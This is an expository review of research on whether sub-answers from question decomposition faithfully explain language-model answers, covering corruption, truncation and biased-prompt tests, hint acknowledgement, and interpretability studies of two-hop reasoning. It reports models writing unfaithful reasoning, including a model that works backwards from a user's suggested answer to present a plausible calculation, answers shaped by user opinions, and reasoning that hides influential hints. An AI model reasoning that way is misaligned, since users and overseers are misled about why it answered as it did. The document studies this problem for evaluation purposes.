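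Sub-answers alone do not fully explain an answer. Jacovi and colleagues draw on psychological research which suggests that people understand behaviour in terms of what an actor treated as true, what caused it to do so, and what would have happened if it had not. When an explanation leaves out one of these parts, people may guess it wrongly. The sub-answer "Neil Bush" suggests what the system treated as true, but it does not show which words in the passage led to that name, or whether the direct answer would have changed if the system had named Ken Leonard.

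### The causal view

On the causal view, an explanation has to identify what led to the answer. Barez and colleagues require the stated reasons to be sound, causally relevant and complete. To test for relevance, they propose replacing a statement with its opposite. If the model still gives the same answer, the statement was irrelevant.

Replacing the sub-answer "Neil Bush" with "Ken Leonard" in a display made with probes cannot change the direct answer, because the system never received the sub-answer. The sub-answer could still report something that the system worked out on its way to the direct answer, just as a thermometer reading reports the fever that causes a patient's symptoms without causing them itself. This is true of the composing system. But the recalling system produces the same sub-answer, so the probe gives no reason to think that it is true of any particular system.

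The best argument for the causal view is that people who want to fix a system need to know what went wrong. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign, while the car's reasoning text reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the text would look for the wrong fault. Similarly, a developer who wants to correct the answer "Laura Bush" needs to know whether the system confused two members of the family at the second step or never took two steps.

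Under both the causal view and the demanding functional view, the right test of an explanation is often to change the passage and see whether the system responds as the explanation implies. The views conflict only over a difference in process that no such test could reveal. A supporter of the causal view would say that one of the explanations was still false, and could add that users may meet a case that nobody tested.

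Under the causal view, an explanation can omit some of the internal computations. Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete chain of thought can still be informative. If changing its written steps changes the answer, they regard it as partially transparent, even though it may omit other causes.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, go further in defending incomplete explanations, arguing that researchers have often mistaken incompleteness for unfaithfulness, because any readable text has to compress what happens inside a model. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and studied cases where the model's reasoning text did not mention the hint. When they gave the model that text with the original question and no hint, the hinted answer still became more likely. So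 the text carried part of the hint's influence, even though readers would not have learned about the professor from it. A chain-of-thought decomposition could likewise contribute to the final answer without showing why the model chose its sub-answers.

### What factored decomposition explains

Factored decomposition has the strongest claim to be a causal explanation, because the sub-answers are inputs to the final step. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that changing the sub-answers altered the final answer more often than changing an ordinary chain of thought did. In ModularQA, the sub-answers and the final answer are even more closely connected, since the last sub-answer is the final answer. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers still need to verify any claim that a system is interpretable by design.

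With factored decomposition, the final step receives the original question along with the sub-answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the model could ignore sub-answers that do not fit its biases. They found that the sub-answers occasionally supported more than one answer choice. The model then picked one, sometimes correctly, without giving a reason, so the display omits the step that settled the answer.

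The display doesn't show how the model reached the sub-answers either. The model might have produced "Neil Bush" from a stored fact about who founded the company, or from an association between Texas businessmen and the Bush family. Splitting the sub-question further would only produce smaller questions, and nobody could see how the model answered those.

This objection is weaker than it may look, since every explanation stops somewhere. A mechanic can explain that a car won't start because its battery is flat without explaining battery chemistry. Readers can also check the answers to smaller questions more easily. But a reader who wants to know why the system answered "Neil Bush" needs more than the sub-answer, just as a driver who wants to know why the battery went flat needs more than the first diagnosis.

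The choice of sub-questions matters more, because the model writes them after reading the whole original question, including any answer choices and any opinion the user has added. If a user mentions that they suspect Laura Bush, the model might ask several sub-questions about her and none about Neil Bush's parents. Every sub-answer could then be correct, and the selection could still push the final step towards the wrong woman. Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts doesn't prevent this, because the bias enters before the model answers any of them.

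The prompt can also influence which sub-questions the model writes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues included 14 worked examples in their prompt, and the model often wrote a sub-question for each answer choice to eliminate the wrong ones. They attribute this pattern to the examples. A reader who saw only the display could easily mistake it for a strategy the model had chosen for that question.

Even without these problems, factored decomposition would explain the answer that the procedure produced, which may differ from the answer the model gives directly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a model on 300 yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA. It answered 77.0% correctly when asked directly and 83.0% with factored decomposition, so the two methods must have given different answers to at least 18 questions. The sub-answers could not explain the direct answers to those questions, because they led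 to different answers.

Even when the direct answer and the answer from factored decomposition agree, the model may have reached them in different ways. Suppose a user receives the direct answer "Barbara Bush" and asks why. A developer then runs factored decomposition, gets the same answer by way of Neil Bush, and shows the user the sub-answers. These give the user good reason to believe the answer is correct. But the model may have recalled the name when it answered directly, and the developer has only shown that it can also get there in two steps.

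The objection does not apply if the product answers every question by factored decomposition. The user then receives only the procedure's answer, so there is no separate direct answer to explain. The sub-answers can explain the procedure's answer to the extent that the final step depends on them, but they do not explain why the model chose those sub-questions or how it answered each one.

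## Whether the answer depends on the stated sub-answers

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested how far a model's final answer depends on its written reasoning. They removed parts of the reasoning, inserted mistakes into it and added misleading cues to the prompt, then checked whether the answer changed. They compared factored decomposition, chain-of-thought decomposition and ordinary chain of thought, which has no sub-questions.

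### The 2023 experiments

The experiments used a single model with the same base as Claude 1.3, an early model from the AI company Anthropic. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. HotpotQA (only its yes-or-no questions) and StrategyQA, which includes the question about Aristotle's laptop, are well suited to decomposition. OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

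One example question is whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The two sub-questions, about when each band formed, don't depend on each other, so in factored decomposition the model can answer both immediately without revising its list. In the final step, the model receives the original question with the answers 1996 and 2004, and chooses "Yes".

The model answered 81.8% of the questions correctly with factored decomposition, 85.6% with chain-of-thought decomposition and 86.0% with ordinary chain of thought. It scored 79.7% when the prompt contained worked examples but no reasoning. Isolating the sub-questions therefore lowered accuracy by about four points compared with ordinary chain of thought, and left it only about two points higher than with no written reasoning.

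The answer "yes" follows from the dates 1996 and 2004, but the model may not have used them. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines two extremes. A model reasons stepwise if it always gives the answer that correctly follows from the intermediate result in the text, even when someone has replaced that result with a value that doesn't fit the question. It reasons by skipping the step if it always gives the correct answer to the original question, whatever the intermediate result is.

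If someone changed the date for The Shins from 1996 to 2010, a stepwise model would change its answer to "No", but a step-skipping model would still answer "Yes".

### Shortening and altering the reasoning

In the truncation test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each step in turn, starting with no reasoning, and asked the model for its final answer each time. If the model already chooses "Yes" when it has seen only the date for The Shins, it did not need the stated date for Paramore. Their summary score is higher when the model needs more of the text to reach its eventual answer. Ordinary chain of thought scored 10.8, chain-of-thought decomposition 11.7 and factored decomposition 20.5. On this test, writing the reasoning as sub-questions made little difference unless the model also answered them separately.

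A model can settle on an answer early without disregarding its reasoning. One of their questions asks whether Bright Eyes and Disturbed are both rock bands from America. If the first sub-answer were that Bright Eyes is British, the answer would be "No" whatever came next, and a model that relied entirely on its stated sub-answers could stop there.

In the corruption test, the same model inserted a mistake into one step and rewrote every later step to follow from it. The model then gave a final answer again, with the altered text in place of the original. The test was repeated for three randomly chosen steps in each piece of reasoning. The answer changed in 9.6% of cases for ordinary chain of thought, 28.7% for chain-of-thought decomposition and 33.6% for factored decomposition.

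One question was whether spiders can help eggplant farmers control parasites. In the original factored decomposition, the sub-answers listed insects among the pests and supported the view that spiders could control them. After the model altered one sub-answer, claiming that spiders do not eat pests, its final answer changed from yes to no.

The model changed its answer in 33.6% of cases, but some mistakes shouldn't change the answer, so it didn't necessarily disregard its sub-answers in the rest. Radhakrishnan and colleagues inspected altered texts and found that over two-thirds contained an error that almost certainly should have changed the answer. If that share also holds for factored decomposition alone, the model changed its answer in at most about half of the cases where it should have. The equivalent figure for ordinary chain of thought is about one in seven.

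The model also sometimes corrected the inserted mistake. In an ordinary chain of thought about what happens to a person who sees a full moon, the altered step was that the person would turn into a werewolf. The model then wrote steps concluding that nothing special happens, and gave that as its final answer. The test counts this answer as unchanged, even though it matches the end of the text. If such corrections are more common in free text than in sub-answers, they account for part of the gap between the methods.

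### Biasing the prompt

The other tests add a cue that should not affect the answer. If the cue lowers accuracy but does not appear in the stated reasoning, something outside that reasoning has influenced the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues looked through the reasoning from both tests below and found no mention of the cue.

In one test, the user says they think a wrong answer is correct but asks for the model's view. For example, the user might suggest that The Shins did not form before Paramore. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model's context includes this opinion while it works out when each band formed. In factored decomposition, the context includes the opinion only when the model writes the sub-questions and when it gives the final answer.

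| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every worked example has the answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

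Chain-of-thought decomposition did worst when the user suggested a wrong answer, although it had easily beaten ordinary chain of thought on inserted mistakes. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points when the model was given worked examples and wrote no reasoning, and it fell further with both methods that reason in one continuous text. Writing the reasoning as sub-questions and sub-answers therefore did not prevent the user's opinion from affecting the model's answers when that opinion stayed in its context throughout. The drops were partly due to the datasets, because half of the questions had only two choices, which left only one wrong answer to suggest.

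In the other test, the correct choice in every worked example was A, and the researchers measured accuracy on questions with a different correct choice. Accuracy changed little with any of the three methods. The researchers attribute the small gain for factored decomposition to noise and see no clear difference in faithfulness between the methods on this test. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell by 7.1 points.

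Another experiment shows that isolation can help for the wrong reason. Users introduced themselves and their opinions, then asked a related question about philosophy, politics or research on language processing. A model unaffected by those opinions should disagree with the user about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and in about 5% with the other two methods.

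Radhakrishnan and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the model openly discussed the user's views and tried to answer in line with them. They think factored decomposition probably reduced the influence of those views because the sub-questions left out information the model needed to work out what the user believed. They tentatively conclude that the reduction is not a clear sign of greater faithfulness. On ordinary questions, the model also sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without more context, which may partly explain why factored decomposition was less accurate.

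### Combining the tests

Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank factored decomposition as the most faithful method, followed by chain-of-thought decomposition and then ordinary chain of thought. To get this ranking, they averaged the two bias tests, put the three resulting measures on a scale from 0 to 1, and weighted them equally. They make no claim about which measure matters most.

Factored decomposition scores best on all three measures, so it ranks first under any weighting. The order of the other two methods depends on the weights. If each measure is rescaled so that the lowest of the three scores is 0 and the highest is 1, chain-of-thought decomposition averages about 0.30 and ordinary chain of thought about 0.13. Leaving out the inserted-mistakes measure reverses the order, with chain-of-thought decomposition at about 0.05 and ordinary chain of thought at about 0.19.

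The choice should depend on what the reader of an explanation wants to know. The corruption test should matter most to someone who plans to correct a wrong sub-answer and expects the final answer to change accordingly. The suggested answers should matter more to someone who worries that the system's answers are biased towards what users want to hear, and on that concern chain-of-thought decomposition seems to make things worse.

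Later research also gives reasons to doubt that these measures all capture the same quality. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* examines whether optimising a model for one test also improves its results on others. In one case, optimising for a test that paraphrases the reasoning changed a measure based on the model's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) by only 0.002, with a confidence interval that included zero.

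Researchers can check the tests themselves by applying them to models whose reasoning they have deliberately altered, as in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025). For example, one model is altered to represent Rihanna as a researcher and another to represent her as a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer. An explanation that calls her a lawyer is faithful only for the second model, so a good test should score it higher for that model. The same approach covers multi-hop questions, where researchers also need to distinguish between models that reach the same answer in different ways.

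### Dependence on a misleading step

If no change to the sub-answers could alter the final answer, they are not the reason for it, so a faithful explanation requires some dependence on them. That dependence isn't sufficient, because the model may have generated sub-answers to fit a final answer it was already likely to give.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such a case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The problem was to find the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and gave 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. When the problem was the square root of 0.64, which the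 model can calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

A reader of the cosine example sees a calculation in a sensible order, with a cosine of 0.8 and a product of 4. If someone changed the 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well answer 3 and so pass a corruption test. The final answer would depend on the stated cosine, but the explanation would not show that the cosine came from the user's answer.

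A bias can also shape the reasoning and the answer together. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examines how models that process both images and text respond when a user pushes them towards a wrong answer. In the large majority of cases, the model either gave in to the user in both its reasoning and its final answer or resisted in both. The paper calls a model faithful when the two match. By that standard, a model that writes biased reasoning and then follows it is faithful, but its reasoning would not help a reader decide whether to trust the answer.

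### What isolation leaves in

Factored decomposition removes the user's opinion from the contexts in which the model answers sub-questions, but only if the sub-questions do not repeat it. It cannot remove a bias that comes from the facts of the question itself. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses questions of this kind from BBQ, a dataset designed to reveal social biases. In one, two women are on a conference panel. One uses a wheelchair and takes notes, and the other has blonde hair and answers questions confidently. The model must say which of them knew the material. A sub-question such as "Was the woman in the wheelchair prepared?" would carry the possible source of bias into the separate context.

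Luo and colleagues wrote their own version of factored decomposition and tested it on 100 BBQ questions with three newer models. For each question, they changed one piece of information at a time, such as a person's disability or behaviour, and measured how much the answers shifted. They correlated these shifts with how often the model's explanations cited each piece. A correlation of 1 would mean that explanations cite information in line with its influence on the answers.

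The correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.73 to 0.78 for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 0.62 to 0.72 for Gemma-4-12B. All three changes are in the direction expected from the 2023 results, but the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. A second measure was whether reading the explanation helped another language model predict the answers to edited questions. On this measure, factored decomposition produced small gains for the two Qwen models and a loss for Gemma.

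They also counted influences that affected Qwen3.5-27B's answers much more than its explanations suggested. There were 12 with ordinary prompting, and factored decomposition did not reduce that number. Their own method cut it to 6. It finds information that the explanation doesn't cite, deletes it from the question and asks again. Combining the two methods worked best for reducing cases where explanations cite information that had little effect on the answer, which fell from 25 to 12.

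BBQ is a hard test for factored decomposition because the passages never state the answer, so a model can rely on stereotypes instead. The results may understate how well the method works on questions like the one about The Shins, where each sub-question has a checkable factual answer. But they suggest that the large gains in 2023 will not carry over to every model and kind of question.

### Editing sub-answers in later models

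Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran a stricter version of the corruption test. One of their datasets, AVeriTeC, contains factual claims that a system checks by answering between one and seven yes-or-no sub-questions. A fixed rule turns the sub-answers into a verdict, so the researchers knew what the verdict should be after every edit. In the 2023 test, researchers would have had to judge whether each inserted mistake should change the answer.

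The researchers tested 12 openly available models on 178 claims. On average, the verdict matched the model's own sub-answers in about 72% of cases. They then flipped correct sub-answers or corrected wrong ones, and asked for the verdict again. The verdict matched both before and after the edit in only about 49% of cases. So in nearly a quarter of cases, a reader would have seen a verdict that fit the sub-answers, but the model did not update it when they changed.

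Larger models weren't consistently better. Falcon 3 7B passed both checks on 76% of the claims, while Qwen3-235B, more than thirty times as large, passed on 10%. The models could also judge about 82% of the claims correctly without writing any sub-answers, so they could have reached those verdicts without relying on the sub-answers. The researchers turned off the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen models, so these figures may not apply when such models reason at length.

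If an edit makes a sub-answer false, a model could sensibly ignore it and keep the correct verdict. Somov and colleagues therefore warned two of the models that someone might have altered the sub-answers and told them to give the sub-answers priority over the original material. Even the strongest version of this instruction, which called the sub-answers the ultimate truth, had mixed effects. The share of claims on which both checks succeeded rose from 26% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 31% to 21% for Qwen 3 8B.

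Further training, which taught Qwen 3 8B to prefer responses that followed edited sub-answers, raised its accuracy on the claims from 63% to 92%. Its verdicts also matched its own sub-answers in 93% of cases, up from 72%. But the share that passed both checks barely changed, going from 31% to 29%. Anyone who looked only at the displays would have thought the sub-answers had become a much better explanation.

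The failures almost disappeared when the model had to pass its sub-answers to an external program that applied the rule. Somov and colleagues infer that models often struggled to apply the rule themselves, but conclude that capable models bypassed the written steps on a code-reading task. The program removes both problems because it works only from the sub-answers. ModularQA does something similar by using the last sub-answer as the final answer. A developer can therefore make the answer depend on the sub-answers if a simple rule can combine them, as with the two dates in the question about The Shins.

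Across the datasets as a whole, models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected a mistake, although the difference was smallest for AVeriTeC. A user who corrects a wrong sub-answer in such a system should check that the final answer has changed accordingly.

### Reasoning models

Many newer systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Researchers often give them a test much like the 2023 suggested-answer test, adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the responses that the hint had influenced. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported 39% for the same model.

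The difference doesn't show that the model became more faithful. The later study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model in the meantime. Even at the higher figure, about one in four influenced responses didn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found that an unacknowledged hint can still act through the written reasoning, so a failure to mention the hint doesn't prove that the answer didn't depend on the reasoning.

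A hint might lead to one obviously bad step, or it might slightly bias many steps that each look reasonable. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes distinguishing these cases by restarting the model's reasoning from different points and seeing where the hinted answer becomes more likely. If the bias builds up gradually, a reader who checks each step for an obvious error would probably miss it.

Some of a hint's influence may be detectable before the model writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes classifiers that Mirtaheri and Belkin trained to predict from a model's internal state whether it would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifiers did as well as a language model that read the complete text, and after the reasoning they did better. This shows that the internal state contained information about the hint that the reader could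 not get from the text, though it does not prove that the model had settled on its answer in advance.

Higher accuracy on question-answering tests is not evidence that reasoning models rely on the reasoning they write. *RFEval* (2026) describes a test that gives models reasoning in favour of a wrong answer. A faithful model, meaning one that relies on that reasoning, will then answer wrongly. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the paper reports no reliable relationship between accuracy and faithfulness (a correlation of 0.09, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.31).

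The model's uncertainty may be a more useful warning sign. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how much an answer depended on steps other than those that should logically support it. This dependence correlated with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with coefficients between 0.48 and 0.88. The correlation was weaker for intermediate steps further from the answer, and sometimes negative. A system that displays sub-answers might therefore warn readers when the model has low confidence in the final answer, but low confidence in an early sub-answer would be harder to interpret.

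### Intermediate facts inside the model

A model that answers directly does not write down any intermediate facts, so these interventions on written reasoning cannot show whether its answer depends on one. Some researchers have therefore looked for such facts in the model's internal computations.

Lindsey and colleagues investigated this for a question that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered from memory. Asked to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". To trace how, they built a more readable approximation of the model from features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The approximation showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, which they then tested in the original model.

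When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas became weaker and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", California's capital. This resembles a corruption test, except that they changed an intermediate fact inside the model instead of in its written reasoning.

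They also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a two-step path and a shortcut at the same time. "Texas" would be a true part of the explanation, since replacing it changed the answer, but a display with only the sub-answers "Texas" and "Austin" would leave out the shortcut.

This is strong evidence about one example but weak evidence about how often models work this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to present. The model also had to recall where Dallas is, whereas the systems Xie and colleagues tested were given a passage. A comparable experiment on the Ignite! Learning question would be to suppress the system's internal representation of Neil Bush and check whether "Barbara Bush" became less likely.

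*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports signs of the same process in another model, Gemma-2-27B. The researchers gave the model pairs such as Lausanne and Bern, a city and the capital of its country, and it had to continue the pattern. The prompt never named the country, but they found evidence that the model first identified it, mainly through a small number of attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text.

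*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the intermediate entity could be read from a model's internal state by the fifth layer, before the second step began. This shows only that the information was present, so replacing Texas with California is better evidence that the answer depends on the intermediate entity.

No general account yet explains how models answer two-hop questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as unclear whether they split such a question into separate steps or store the combined relationship, in which case "capital of the state containing" works like a single fact about Dallas. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that much of a model's reasoning happens internally, but accepts that the evidence does not locate it in one layer or one kind of internal representation.

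Answering directly may require a model to store facts differently than writing out the steps does. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* trained models on questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" and measured how much they could learn. The results supported the hypothesis that a model must learn each fact twice to answer directly, but only once if it can write out its reasoning. Presumably, it needs one copy for when the fact is the first step and another for when it is the second. If so, a model could correctly name Bob's mother and her boss in separate sub-answers but be unable to combine those facts when asked the original question directly.

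## What sub-answers reveal about errors in the answer

A wrong sub-answer can be a sign that the final answer is also wrong, even if the system never used the sub-answer. Researchers can measure how strong a sign it is by checking answers and sub-answers against the correct ones, before any user sees them.

### Four combinations of right and wrong

Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, studied visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about an image. In their example, a photograph shows yellow bananas and the question is "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" One sub-question is whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow. The table gives their interpretation of each combination of right and wrong answers to the main question and sub-question, and shows how often each occurred with Pythia, a leading system from 2018.

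| Final answer | Sub-answer | What may have happened | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (right) | "Yellow" (right) | The system may have judged ripeness by colour, though the match doesn't prove it | 50.1% |
| "Yes" (right) | "Green" (wrong) | It used a shortcut, got lucky or relied on another clue, such as black spots | 19.7% |
| "No" (wrong) | "Yellow" (right) | It failed to connect the colour with ripeness | 17.4% |
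| "No" (wrong) | "Green" (wrong) | Its mistake about the colour may explain the wrong answer | 12.8% |

These figures come from VQA-introspect, a dataset that Selvaraju and colleagues built. It contains about 238,000 sub-questions for some 77,000 questions that require reasoning. Three trained crowd workers wrote sub-questions for each original question, and an average of 3.1 remained after duplicates were removed. The sub-questions cover only what is visible in the image, such as an object's colour or position. The original questions also require background knowledge, such as what colour a ripe banana is.

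Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether the sub-questions were sufficient by showing workers the correct sub-answers without the image and asking them the original question. At least two out of three workers answered correctly for 89.3% of the questions. When workers saw neither the image nor the sub-answers, the figure was 52%, which is high because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer. So the sub-answers usually contain the visual information needed for the final answer. The test can't show that each sub-answer is necessary, because people may be able to answer the question some other way.

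Pythia got the sub-question wrong in about 28% of the cases where its final answer was right (28.14% in the paper's introduction, 28.27% in its detailed results). In 9% of the cases with a right final answer, it got every sub-question wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that Pythia used shortcuts, but point out that wrong sub-answers can have other causes. Pythia might have used the yellow colour to judge ripeness but failed to connect it with the word "yellow", or it might have misinterpreted the sub-question.

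The shares in the table also show how well a single sub-answer predicts whether the final answer is right, although the paper does not calculate this. Pythia's final answer was wrong in 30% of all cases, in 39% of those with a wrong sub-answer, and in 26% of those with a right one. The difference is small, partly because each case pairs the original question with only one of its sub-questions, and a system can get the colour right but still misjudge something else that matters.

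Selvaraju and colleagues then trained Pythia to look at the same parts of the image for a question and its sub-questions. When the trained version gave a right final answer, its sub-answer was also right 77% of the time, up from 72%. Its accuracy on the original questions barely changed. The final answer was still wrong 39% of the time when the sub-answer was wrong, and 26% of the time when it was right. A user would have seen fewer contradictions, but each sub-answer would have been no more useful for spotting errors in the final answer than before.

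Later work on models that process images and text divides these combinations further. *See, Think, Use* (2026) tests whether a model can draw boxes around the relevant objects and whether it can answer the question from a written description instead of the image. If the boxes are right but the answer from the description is wrong, the paper attributes the error to the model's thinking. If both are right but the answer from the image is wrong, the paper concludes that the model saw the objects but did not use what it saw. *VRIQ* (2026) separates perception from reasoning in models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but treats the resulting labels as diagnostic signals, not as proof of what caused an error.

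### Right answers with wrong sub-answers

For HotpotQA, the main evidence on these combinations comes from Tang and colleagues' tests of three systems, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA. Between 49.8% and 60.4% of the correctly answered questions had at least one wrong sub-answer. For these figures, a sub-answer was right only if it matched the reference exactly, so "City of Angels" would be wrong if the reference were "City of Angels (film)". Under the scoring rule that accepts near matches, the range falls to 38% to 49%.

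Xie and colleagues suggest that badly written sub-questions could have contributed to these failures, since a model generated them. But an annotator checked each one and corrected it where necessary, so bad writing probably explains only a few of the failures. Unfamiliar wording may matter more. The second sub-question has the same correct answer as the original question, and it should be easier because it names the film or person that the system would otherwise have to identify. Yet DFGN's F1 score fell from 72 on the original questions to 61 on the second sub-questions. A system that can answer the harder version of a question presumably has the fact it needs for the easier one, so the wording must cause some of the wrong sub-answers.

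The percentages below show how often the final answer was wrong after each kind of sub-answer. They are calculated from Tang and colleagues' counts, with near matches accepted as correct.

| System | Final answer wrong, all questions | When the first sub-answer is wrong | When the second sub-answer is wrong | When both sub-answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 29% | 35% | 54% | 10% |
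| DecompRC | 23% | 27% | 58% | 8% |
| CogQA | 33% | 40% | 71% | 10% |

A wrong first sub-answer barely raises the chance that the final answer is wrong. With DecompRC, for example, a mistake about the film in the Guns N' Roses question would raise the chance of a wrong year from 23% to only 27%. This fits the suspicion that the systems often find the final answer without identifying the film, and *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* found that only 27% of a sample of HotpotQA bridge questions needed more than one hop.

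A wrong second sub-answer is a much stronger warning, but a less useful one. It should be the same as the final answer, so anyone who can tell that it's wrong can usually judge the final answer directly. A reader who can't tell can still notice when the two differ, as in the "Laura Bush" example. When exactly one of the two was right, Tang and colleagues found that it was the final answer in 72% of cases for DFGN, 68% for DecompRC and 48% for CogQA. A reader who always trusted the second sub-answer in these cases would have been wrong more often than right with DFGN and DecompRC.

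Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) repeated the test with a newer model, Gemma-3-27B, in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* They first discarded every question that the models in their study could answer without all the relevant documents, which removed many of the shortcuts. In English, about 12% of the right answers still came with at least one wrong sub-answer. This is far below the figures for the older systems, but the comparison is rough because the questions and scoring differed.

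The failures were more common when the documents and the question were in different languages. When the model answered a Chinese question correctly, it got only the first sub-question wrong 33% of the time. Meng and colleagues then looked at English questions that the model answered correctly despite failing the first sub-question. They removed words from the documents and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. The document with the intermediate fact accounted for at least a third of the total effect. The model had therefore used this document even though it could not state the fact when asked, so judging its reading by the first sub-answer would have underestimated it.

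### Wrong answers with right sub-answers

In the opposite case, every sub-answer is right and the final answer is wrong. Press and colleagues named this problem the compositionality gap in 2022. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) recounts that they asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and found that the models often failed to combine two facts they could recall separately. The 2025 paper confirms the gap in newer models, including versions of Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

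Small models can answer both sub-questions correctly and still get the combined question wrong. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. Each model answered at least 19 of the 20 sub-questions correctly at each hop, but only 11 to 14 of the combined questions. A typical mistake was to stop at the intermediate fact. For example, a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country might answer "Denmark". A reader who saw the sub-answers "Denmark" and "Copenhagen" would notice this mistake at once.

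A system can get both sub-answers right and still get the final answer wrong. Studies report how often this happens as a share of different totals, but the share of wrong final answers where it happens shows how many errors checking the sub-answers would miss. Meng and colleagues report 14% for Gemma-3-27B in English, and up to 18% in other languages. Tang and colleagues' counts give 14% to 17% for the three older systems. So for about one in seven wrong final answers, even someone who could check every sub-answer perfectly would find no mistake in them, and would have to notice that the final answer doesn't follow.

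Other apparent failures to combine facts may be failures of knowledge. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Composition Collapse* that a model can answer a sub-question correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. They therefore asked about each fact in several wordings, and kept a question only if the model answered consistently and got every sub-question right. The consistency check removed between 15% and 44% of the questions that would have passed on the sub-questions alone. A user shown the sub-answers to one of those questions would have seen only correct ones, though the model might have answered some of them differently if the wording had changed.

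The questions that passed both checks were about dates, such as which of two inventions came first. On those that needed only two facts, Qwen3-8B always combined the facts correctly, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% of the time and DeepHermes-3 failed 47%. Each figure rests on 25 questions or fewer. The three models were about equally accurate on the individual facts, so how well two correct sub-answers predict a correct final answer depends heavily on the model.

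Yu and colleagues also found that letting models write out their reasoning reduced these failures by a factor of three to five. Supplying the sub-questions helps too. Meng and colleagues took the questions where Gemma had answered both sub-questions correctly but given a wrong final answer, and guided it through the sub-questions before asking for the final answer again. Its average F1 score on these questions rose from 7% to 40%, so the guidance corrected many of the answers but not most of them.

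### How much one wrong sub-answer should change a reader's mind

Xie and colleagues report the figures closest to the display described throughout, because they later showed the same probes to people. They tested two models, T5 and BART, on the 676 HotpotQA questions with silver decompositions and judged every answer by hand. T5 got 617 final answers right and 59 wrong. It answered 85.09% of the sub-questions correctly when its final answer was right and 64.41% when that answer was wrong. The difference was slightly larger for BART, at 85.59% and 60.76% respectively.

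These percentages show how often a sub-answer is wrong when the final answer is wrong or right, whereas a reader wants to know how likely the final answer is to be wrong when a sub-answer is wrong. Xie and colleagues do not calculate this, but it follows from their figures. Suppose someone checks one sub-answer for each of T5's 676 questions. The checked sub-answer will be wrong for 21 (35.59%) of the 59 questions with a wrong final answer and for 92 (14.91%) of the 617 with a right one. So 21 of the 113 wrong sub-answers (19%) belong to a question with a wrong final answer. Before any sub-answer is checked, the chance that the final answer is wrong is 59 in 676, or 9%.

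More generally, if *p* is the share of final answers that are wrong, the chance of error after one wrong sub-answer is

0.3559*p* / (0.3559*p* + 0.1491(1 − *p*)).

| Final answers wrong overall | After one wrong sub-answer | After one right sub-answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 19% | 7% |
| 50% | 70% | 43% |

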